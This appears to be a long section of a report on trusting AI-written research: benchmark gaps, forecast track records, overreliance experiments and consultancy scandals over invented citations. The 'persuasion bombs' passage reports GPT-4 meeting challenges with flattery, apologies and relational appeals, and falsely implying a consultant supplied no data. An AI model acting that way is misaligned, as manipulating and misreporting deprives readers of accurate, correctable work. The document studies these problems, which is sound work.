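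Success on benchmarks can also overstate how well a model performs at work. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam is arguing for a position and inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large gap entirely to these problems.

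Readers may not be able to tell in advance which tasks suit a model. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used logs from the evaluation group METR to test several explanations of why agents are much stronger at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them. The author mostly blames the data and the method for this, but also came to think that no simple, measurable property of a task explains the pattern. If so, a reader who thinks her question resembles the test questions because it looks similar may easily be wrong.

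One property that does keep coming up is whether a computer can check the answer. Where it can, as in programming and mathematics, developers can train models cheaply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in those two fields, but warns that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks that are harder to verify. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* calls ease of checking the standard explanation for the gap between the two kinds of task.

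The most serious problem for the track-record argument is that easy checking lets testers compile a long record and also lets developers train the skill. The longest records will therefore tend to come from the work models do best, a sampling bias that more test questions won't remove.

Developers can make a test a worse guide to a model's performance on other tasks by training the model on tasks that resemble the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of METR's test had only six tasks of two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised its model's measured time horizon by training on such contests, without making the model any better at other long tasks.

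### Work that is hard to score

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models are rapidly improving at work relevant to AI research and development, and that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Two of the open-ended tasks are unusually close to writing a report. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful and that the models rated arguments less well than people did. A model that does very well on checkable work may therefore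 still be worse than a person at telling good arguments from bad ones, which is a large part of synthesis.

The models are improving at this work too. The same article reports that newer ones such as Opus 5.5 design tests at a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each score requires an expert's time and judgment, so few scores accumulate, and experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

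### A record kept by one organisation

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by keeping its own record. Suppose a city's transport authority regularly uses AI research reports. It tells the agent to give a probability for every forecast that can later be checked against events. Before the outcome is known, a member of staff logs all these forecasts with the date, the model version, the exact question and the source that will be used to check the outcome. Because every forecast is logged, nobody can later count only the successful ones.

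The first five entries might look like this.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger numbers on Line 4 rise in March | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The new depot opens by 1 June | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Fuel costs fall by the summer | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Drivers strike before July | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| The council approves the fare increase | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

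The squared differences add up to 0.79, so the Brier score is 0.79 / 5 = 0.158. If fuel costs had fallen, the score would have been 0.078. One event outside the agent's control roughly doubled the score, so readers can learn almost nothing about the agent from five forecasts.

To see how many are enough, suppose a source says p for events that happen with frequency q. Its expected Brier score is

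q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for poor calibration. It is zero when p equals q, so a source scores best by stating its honest probability, which is why developers use the score as a training reward. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfectly calibrated source.

A good source that assigns 80% to the more likely outcome of each question, and is right 80% of the time, would have an expected score of 0.16. A mediocre source that assigns 70% and is right 70% of the time would have an expected score of 0.21. If the good source became overconfident and assigned 95% while still being right 80% of the time, its expected score would rise to about 0.18.

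The next table shows how often the good source would have the better score after a given number of forecasts, if each source answers its own set of unrelated questions.

| Forecasts from each source | Good source beats always saying 50% | Good source beats the mediocre one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 71% |
| 30 | 97% | 82% |
| 100 | over 99% | 95% |
| 300 | over 99% | over 99% |

About thirty forecasts are enough to separate a good source from a useless one. After ten, the mediocre source would still look better than the good one more than a quarter of the time. The authority would need close to 290 forecasts from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional significance test. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed. The gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench was 0.025, half the gap in this example. At that gap, with the same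 amount of luck in the scores, the better source would need about 400 forecasts to come out ahead 95% of the time.

Real logs contain less information than their length suggests, because forecasts are often related. If a recession hits the city, twenty forecasts about passengers, fares and advertising income may all fail together. An agent can also score well because the questions are easy, so the authority should have its staff forecast the same questions before they read the report. Comparing the two sets of forecasts removes much of the effect of luck and shows whether the agent does better than the staff, which is what the authority needs to know.

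Time is a bigger obstacle. At two forecasts a week, the log would take about a year to reach 100, and the provider may have replaced the model by then. The authority can't reuse the old questions to test the new model, because its training data may include the outcomes. Instructing the model to disregard them is not reliable, judging by the title of *Simulated ignorance fails*, a 2026 study cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026). Several cities that use the same agent could pool their logs and reach 100 within months.

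Even a long log covers only one part of each report. If the agent has been right about passenger numbers a hundred times, the authority has good reason to believe its next forecast for Line 4, but much less reason to follow the same report's advice to close the line. That advice depends on how the agent weighed the interests of different passengers and on what it assumed would happen if the line stayed open.

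## Whether readers notice the errors

Experiments suggest that readers will miss many of the mistakes in an AI-written report. In one series of experiments, people who asked GPT-4o about a puzzle accepted almost three quarters of its wrong answers. In another experiment, people caught most wrong answers when they could look at the source, but fewer than half when they read an AI-written explanation instead.

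Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. This differs from heavy reliance, which is sensible if the system is nearly always right. Most of the experiments in this section gave laypeople short tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a minister would notice errors in a 5,000-word report.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. Each person got seven questions of a kind that has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

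Participants could choose to open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore its advice.

In the first experiment, people without the chat answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to it got 71.0% right when GPT-4o had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14. These averages include the many questions on which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat had no effect, wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where people used the chat.

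In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who asked for an answer and got a wrong one followed it 80% of the time. Across all three experiments, the figure was 73%.

| Experiment | Condition | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory, no time limit | 80% |
| 2 | No time limit | 75% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per question | 72% |
| 3 | No bonus or feedback | 80% |
| 3 | Bonus and feedback | 58% |
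| All | | 73% |

In the remaining 27% of cases, people rejected the wrong answer, but about a quarter of them then gave a different wrong answer.

Both figures overstate how much GPT-4o misled people. Many would have given its wrong answer anyway, since people without the chat got more than half of the questions wrong. People may also have asked it mainly about the questions they found hardest. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

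Overreliance also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the AI. With a gain of 25.2 points when GPT-4o was right and a loss of 14.3 when it was wrong, the chat would raise average accuracy if it was right on more than

14.3 / (14.3 + 25.2) = 36%

of the questions, assuming that people followed it equally often whatever its accuracy. A good research agent would easily pass that test. Its readers would still accept most of its wrong answers, though, and one of those could be the claim on which a recommendation depends.

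Readers can't rely on feeling unsure to warn them of errors. In the first experiment, people with the chat rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the advice was wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every question. These ratings averaged 82 with the chat available and 78 without, and were about the same whether GPT-4o had the right answer or the wrong one. Still, an extra 10 points of confidence in these ratings went with 22% higher odds of being right.

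People who trusted AI more were more likely to be misled. In the first experiment, someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers.

The second experiment comes closest to the situation of a busy official. People working alone got 47% of questions right with no time limit and 33% with 30 seconds per question. Under the same 30-second limit, people who used the chat at least twice got 71% right when its answer was right, much better than people working alone with no limit, but only 12% right when its answer was wrong.

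### Written reasons

In two experiments, written reasons made people agree with the AI more often without improving their decisions. The reasons in a research report might therefore not help readers find errors, even though readers can follow the argument and look for the step where it fails.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 proposals from a global health competition, for a total of 3,002 decisions. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only an AI recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw written reasons for the recommendation. The AI was GPT-4, and 72 of the screeners were experts, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*.

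Lane and colleagues compared screeners who had no AI advice with two groups who saw GPT-4's recommendations, either alone or with reasons. Screeners with AI advice were 19% more likely to decide as GPT-4 recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. That figure appears to cover both AI groups, so it doesn't show how much the reasons added. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI. Screeners who saw reasons followed the recommendations more than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better, which suggests the reasons didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The study also found signs that the reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

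Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues obtained a similar result in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026). They gave 320 people short descriptions of students or workers and asked each person to make 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether a worker earned more than a certain amount. Participants also saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly seven times out of ten. One group saw only these predictions, and the other groups also saw explanations that were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

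None of the explanations changed how often people were right. The neutral ones clearly increased how often people followed GPT-4o, and the mildly persuasive ones probably did too. The extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues found that in some cases the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

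The explanations in this experiment contained little that could have exposed an error. GPT-4o wrote them from the same description the participants saw, so they interpreted the facts without adding any. Citations in a report are more useful for finding errors because the reader can compare a claim with its source.

### Source, passage or explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), from Australia's national science agency, tested which aid works best for that comparison. They gave 162 members of the public 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about endangered animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and on average 30% of them were wrong.

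One of the articles was about the capercaillie, a large grouse. Its main finding was that feeding predators elsewhere reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. In the wrong version, breeding success rose by 35% and sightings of predators fell by 70%. Both versions sound plausible, so a layperson would have to check the article to know which is correct.

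A third of the participants had the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a simple search program found to best match the words of the answer. The others read an explanation by the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
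|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 98% |

Let a be the share of right answers that people accepted and r the share of wrong answers that they caught. Since 70% of the answers were right,

judgments correct = 0.7a + 0.3r

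answers accepted = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − r).

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

r = (judgments correct − answers accepted + 0.3) / 0.6.

The overall accuracy of the three groups hardly differed, but someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. The share of wrong answers caught matters more to a reader who wants to find errors, and people who read the explanation caught a far smaller share than those who read the paragraphs or the full article. The explanation readers were just as sure of their judgments as the others, and they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more.

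Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become worse at noticing its mistakes when it also recommends a decision. The paragraphs provided information without recommending a decision.

The experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage, however. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify whatever answer it was given. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped people more. Still, a research agent's own prose is closer to the explanations in this experiment, because the agent writes it to support the report's conclusions.

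How much each aid helped also depended on the kind of answer. For simple facts, such as a location, people were about equally accurate whichever of the three aids they had. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did clearly better than people with the explanation, and probably better than people with the paragraphs. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on. The paragraphs also made people too suspicious, and this group rejected about one right answer in six.

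This suggests that a cited report should print the relevant passage beside each factual claim, and that readers should open the whole source when a claim summarises a study or combines several findings. In the experiment, a search program chose the paragraphs. If the agent that wrote the report chose them instead, it could pick those that supported its claim and leave out a qualification on the next page.

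### Asking the model to defend its answer

A reader with doubts may find it easier to question the AI than to open the source. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4. The consultants were using it to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts and GPT-4's replies.

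When a consultant questioned the analysis, GPT-4's replies typically added statistics and other material to support the original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies contained a wider mix of arguments and appeals to the working relationship. One reply contained an apology for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

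Accounts of the study's size differ: Walsh gives 72 consultants, and Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Both may be right. Walsh describes the 72 as the consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so the 244 could be everyone who used it, though this is a guess. The safer number for the finding about challenges is 72.

The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) objects that the researchers used a model from 2023 and classified its replies with ancient Greek categories of rhetoric (appeals to credibility, logic and emotion). He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 was defending a reasonable position, as a business student might against a professor. In his view, a model asked to validate its answer responds as people do, which is what its developers designed it to do.

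His point about the model's age is fair, since the systems of late 2026 may respond differently. The choice of categories matters less, because a reader who gets more arguments for the same conclusion has the same problem whatever the arguments are called. His doubt that the task had a correct answer would be the most serious objection, but the task closely resembles the business case in the "jagged frontier" experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who also co-authored this study. That case had a correct answer, and consultants with GPT-4 found it less often than those without it. If the task is the same, at least some of GPT-4's arguments supported a wrong recommendation.

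The catalogue of persuasive replies fits the results on written reasons, though it doesn't show how many consultants gave in to the replies. A reader who asks an agent to justify a claim will usually get more text in favour of it, and that kind of text makes people accept wrong answers. According to Walsh, the researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

### Confidence without better work

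In some experiments, people used AI for open-ended judgments, which are closer to the conclusions of a report. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had about 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Participants saw a recent price chart and each made a private forecast for a month ahead (Çelebi 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Half then discussed the stock with colleagues, and the other half could ask ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. The discussion groups became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

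The loss of accuracy is weak evidence because it rests on a single outcome, the price of one stock over one month. If the price had jumped, the more optimistic group would have looked more accurate. The increase in confidence doesn't depend on what the price did, and it agrees with the results of Shaw and Nave. Talking to colleagues may help because they disagree with each other, while each ChatGPT user discussed the question with a single source.

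*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a larger trial, from December 2024, that also measured the quality of the work. The researchers recruited 976 managers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each manager drafted a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They then revised it with no AI, with ordinary GPT-4o, or with a specialised assistant that used GPT-4o in three roles to guide them through a theory of business strategy. Two experts scored both versions without knowing which tool, if any, each manager had used.

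The table shows how much more each AI group's results rose between draft and revision than those of the managers without AI.

| Measure | Ordinary GPT-4o | Specialised assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence in the plan (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Experts' score for quality (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |

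Managers' confidence rose by almost the same amount with both systems, although only ordinary GPT-4o improved the plans, according to the experts' scores. On average, the managers' confidence didn't reflect whether the system had helped them. They were already optimistic before they used any AI, estimating a 63% chance of success on average.

Among the 184 participants with at least ten years of managerial experience, the specialised assistant raised plan quality by 0.42 points and confidence by 0.39, a larger rise in confidence than in the full sample. These results don't support the abstract's claim that experienced managers got better plans "without confidence inflation". Perhaps the phrase means that their extra confidence was justified by better work.

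Education didn't protect people either. Managers with PhDs who used the specialised assistant raised their own estimates of success by 8.4 points more than PhDs without AI, with no clear improvement in quality. Nearly two thirds of them sent it only one message. But the three groups included only 113 PhDs in total, so the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement. The researchers also didn't design the assistant or choose the task with PhDs in mind.

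### Paying people to think for themselves

Effort offers one explanation for overreliance that doesn't require anyone to be gullible. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out herself. Suppose that a right answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working it out costs her λ in time and effort. If she is right with probability P(human) and the AI with probability P(AI), it pays her to accept the AI's answer when

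P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β).

For example, suppose someone gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.2 for the effort of working it out herself. If she would be right 80% of the time, she should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 70% of the time. She knows she would do better herself, but the improvement isn't worth the effort to her. It may well be worth it to the people her decision affects.

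A bonus for right answers that people work out themselves should offset this. Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 blurred images with help from an image-recognition system that displayed its confidence. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 that applied only to images where the system's confidence was low.

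People accepted the system's answer without trying the image themselves in about 51% of cases with no bonus, 13% with the constant bonus and 20% with the targeted one. Accuracy barely changed, from 64.3% with no bonus to 63.2% with the constant bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues consider both changes statistically significant. But the gain from the targeted bonus is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

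This was partly because people gamed the constant bonus. In 45% of cases, they chose to solve the image themselves and then submitted the answer the system had already shown them. Some said they did this for the money. An organisation that pays staff for each claim they confirm could have the same problem, since agreeing with a claim is easier than checking it.

The third experiment by Shaw and Nave was more encouraging. They paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they asked for, compared with 20% in a group without bonuses or feedback, and they followed right answers slightly more often too.

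Even with a bonus and feedback, participants got only 46% of the questions right when GPT-4o had the wrong answer. People with the same bonus and feedback got 64% right on a question without the chat. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, because participants got both or neither. This matters for research reports because an organisation can reward careful reading but can't give readers immediate feedback on claims nobody has checked.

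### From short tasks to long reports

Checking a research report is much harder than any of these tasks. Participants in the study by Irons and colleagues judged an answer in less than a minute, and those who were given the source had one short article in plain English. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, checking one sentence of a real report took about ten minutes. A report also has dozens of claims, some of which depend on several sources. Judging by the results for lists and summaries, AI explanations do the most harm on these multi-source claims.

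The participants also had more reason for suspicion than an ordinary reader. Irons and colleagues told theirs to judge whether the answers were correct, and excluded people who hardly used the material provided. Wrong answers were also common, at 30% in that study and about half in Shaw and Nave's. Someone reading a report to learn about school reform isn't looking for errors in particular, and after twenty sound claims she probably reads the next one less critically. Ordinary readers therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

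Other differences favour real readers. Most participants knew little about the subject, earned a few dollars and would not be affected by the result. An official who has worked on schools for twenty years may notice, without looking anything up, that a figure is ten times too high. She can also take more than 30 seconds and ask a colleague.

Expertise and motivation may not be enough to notice errors, however. The motivated specialists in the *DeepFact* study read full reports and judged only about 61% of the test claims correctly, though errors were unusually common among those claims.

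These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models that were old or small by late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so readers have fewer to miss. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, because people get used to the model being right. Marusich and colleagues compared the explanations they used with ones that newer models wrote from the same instructions. They expect that people would respond to the newer ones in much the same way, but they haven't tested this.

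Participants in the puzzle study could have worked out the answer, and readers who had the full capercaillie article could have found the right figures in it. None of the experiments tested whether readers notice an omission, such as the two larger trials missing from the invented blood pressure report.

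## How organisations check reports, and the cases where they failed

Organisations can assign reviewers, set rules for suppliers and refuse to pay for bad work, which a single reader can't do. Invented references have still got through. In the best-documented case, a consultancy had trained its staff to compare AI output with the sources, and the client went through the footnotes before publication, but neither noticed that several of the cited works did not exist.

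### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that automates welfare penalties, such as pausing unemployment payments. Deloitte had to compare the system's software with the law and government policy. The 237-page report cost A$440,000, or about US$290,000.

According to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released, an official looked at the footnotes three days before Deloitte delivered the final version of its report in July 2025. She sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine of them broken links. This check could not have found the works that later caused the scandal, because they were books and journal articles cited without web addresses.

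Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. The first he saw was a book supposedly by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law. He had never heard of it, and the title didn't fit her field, so he "instantaneously knew" something was wrong, he said in an interview that Newsday (2025) carried. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the press.

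On 22 August, a journalist asked the department about four of the cited works. That afternoon, Deloitte wrote in a draft press statement that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that a few titles did not fully match. But Crawford confirmed that she had never written two of the works, both books, and the department could not find a third, an article by Carolyn Adams. That evening, Deloitte assured the department in a letter that the errors affected only the footnotes and the reference list.

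Five days later the journalist asked about a worse error in the report's discussion of Amato v Commonwealth, a leading case on "robodebt", an earlier, unlawful scheme for calculating welfare debts by computer. The report quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name is Davies, the order has no such paragraphs, and the quotation appears nowhere in it. Deloitte later had to revise its summary of the case in the main text, so its first assurance had been wrong.

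Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing software code. Just before delivering the report, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources. Staff reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. Asking a model to complete a citation is close to asking it to cite from memory, which is when models invent the most references.

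The letter also said that the client already knew what had caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, denied this in a reply that the department released, saying nobody had told her department that AI was the cause. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She demanded the final instalment back, and Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the price. The finance department learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

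Deloitte's account of its checking changed. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with its training and policies. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the client because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The corrected version appeared on 3 October 2025. It removed a dozen references to the two Crawford books and the false quotation, among other things, according to Tadros and Karp's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025). A new passage disclosed the use of AI but, judging by Deloitte's covering letter, described only the approved tool for analysing code and not the editing that had produced the errors. Rudge took the disclosure as a confession that AI had done the core analysis, and concluded that nobody could trust the recommendations. Deloitte's letters suggest a narrower problem, since AI helped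 with the code analysis by agreement and the known errors came from the later editing. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again in February 2026 to make more corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

### Can findings stand without their sources?

Deloitte has maintained throughout that its conclusions are sound. It wrote in the corrected companion document, *Statement of Assurance* (2025), that the updates "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". Whether that can be true depends on what each reference was used for.

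1. Some references are decoration. A sentence that defines a common term is just as good without its footnote.
2. Some support a claim that other evidence also supports. The claim survives, but with less behind it.
3. Some are the claim's only support. Without the source, the claim is a guess until someone finds new evidence.
4. Some sentences are about the source itself, such as "the court said" or "researchers found". If the source doesn't exist, the sentence is false.

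Deloitte's defence is plausible for the technical findings. The review drew partly on interviews and internal documents to identify undetected defects and poor documentation in the welfare system. The nonexistent law book it cited has no bearing on whether the system had these problems.

The legal parts are harder to defend. The false quotation is an example of the last type on the list. Rudge considered it more serious than the invented books because the report was in effect an audit of legal compliance.

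Deloitte's report cited one of the nonexistent Crawford books in six footnotes, with a different page range each time. Within hours of the first press enquiry, Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same real book chapter, without page numbers. That chapter may support all six sentences, but the sentences can hardly have come from it. Deloitte seems to have treated any real source on the subject as good enough, so the original references were probably just for appearance, or what Rudge called "tokens of legitimacy".

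One recommendation, to build the system from separate modules, cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. The journalist pointed out that Carney argues against overly restrictive welfare conditions. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and justified the recommendation by saying that a modular system would make it easier to bring in human review of complex cases. That may be a good reason, but the recommendation then rests on Deloitte's judgment rather than Carney's research.

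Invented references also say something about how carefully a team worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 90% sure that a team was careful. Careful teams deliver reports with invented references 2% of the time, and careless teams 40% of the time. Once the reader learns of the invented references, the odds that the team was careful fall from 9 to

9 × (0.02 / 0.40) = 0.45,

which is a probability of 31%. This matters most for evidence that outsiders can't inspect, such as the interview records that the review cites as "held on file". So the invented books don't refute the technical findings, but they do weaken the reader's grounds for believing them.

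To test the defence properly, someone outside the firm should trace each invented source to the sentences that relied on it, and then to the recommendations that relied on those sentences. Deloitte described its second review as independent, but its own chief risk officer directed it. After the scandal, the department made its own table of references and marked about 45 of the final report's roughly 140 entries for review, more than twenty of them because staff couldn't find the source. The notes in the table are about titles, authors, dates and links, so the department seems to have mostly checked whether the sources exist, without comparing what each one says with the sentence that cites it.

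### Later cases

Deloitte used the same defence in Canada, where it had written a 526-page health staffing plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador at a cost of nearly $1.6 million. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the plan drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that it stood by its recommendations.

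One invented paper was cited for a statement that researchers "found" greater stress and workload among respiratory therapists during the pandemic, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The therapists may well have been more stressed, but the invented paper is no evidence of it. The provincial health department told reporters that the plan's long-term value lies in its model for forecasting staff numbers, according to FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information group. The forecasts may still hold if the model used none of the invented papers, but the conclusions about cost-effectiveness need new evidence.

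In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services told organisations seeking grants to prevent teenage pregnancy that they must teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. The funding notices cited seven studies in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the plaintiffs in a court case over the notices looked up the studies and found that two did not exist. Three others named real authors but the wrong journals, and the nearest real articles did not support the claims. One of those articles was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, but the department had cited it as evidence about adolescents' decisions.

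On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that some of the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He strongly suspected that the department had used AI, but made no finding that it had. He accepted that the department may hold its own views on preventing teenage pregnancy. But Congress has reserved three quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The department can still favour body literacy, but it can't use these studies to show that the approach works.

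The other consultancy reports in the table below had no government client. The firms published them to demonstrate expertise and, in PwC's case, to win work in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026).

KPMG's report described how well-known organisations use AI agents. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all said it described them wrongly, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the report's citations were garbled rather than wholly invented. According to Going Concern, an accounting news site, 5 of the 45 citations were accurate, 28 pointed to a real source but had a reworded title or other false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to identify. KPMG could have found the worst errors before publication by asking the four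 organisations to check what it had written about them.

A footnote in one PwC report ended in "chatgpt.com", according to The Next Web (2026). Another report promoted a PwC product and claimed that governments, including Denmark's and Australia's, relied on it. The Decoder says there is no evidence for that claim. The study of unsupported citations by Onweller and colleagues also came from PwC, so a firm can have experts on the problem without its other reports benefiting.

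Three other cases are less well documented. EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes in May 2026, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) includes South Africa among five government embarrassments. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports the latest accusation against a consultancy.

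| Report | False or disputed material | Found by | What followed | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's plan, for Newfoundland and Labrador's government | At least four research papers | The Independent, November 2025 | Deloitte promised corrections and kept its recommendations | Admitted for some citations |
| EY's study of loyalty programmes | Footnotes | GPTZero, May 2026 | EY withdrew it | Alleged |
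| KPMG's report on AI agents | 40 of 45 citations, and accounts of four organisations | GPTZero, June 2026 | KPMG removed it | Alleged |
| South Africa's AI policy | Citations | In the press by June 2026 | Concerns about accountability | Alleged |
| Four reports by PwC Middle East | Footnotes, sources and claims about customers | GPTZero, July 2026 | PwC said it was updating some citations | Alleged |
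| US health department's funding notices | Five of seven citations | Plaintiffs' lawyer, summer 2026 | A judge criticised the citations | Suspected by the judge |
| Accenture's research paper | Up to 15 citations and case studies | In the press by November 2026 | — | Alleged |

Only Deloitte has clearly admitted that AI contributed to its references. In the other cases, investigators inferred AI use from the kinds of errors they found. The inference is often reasonable, but people also garble titles and cite papers they haven't read. For the KPMG report, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the AI system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed.

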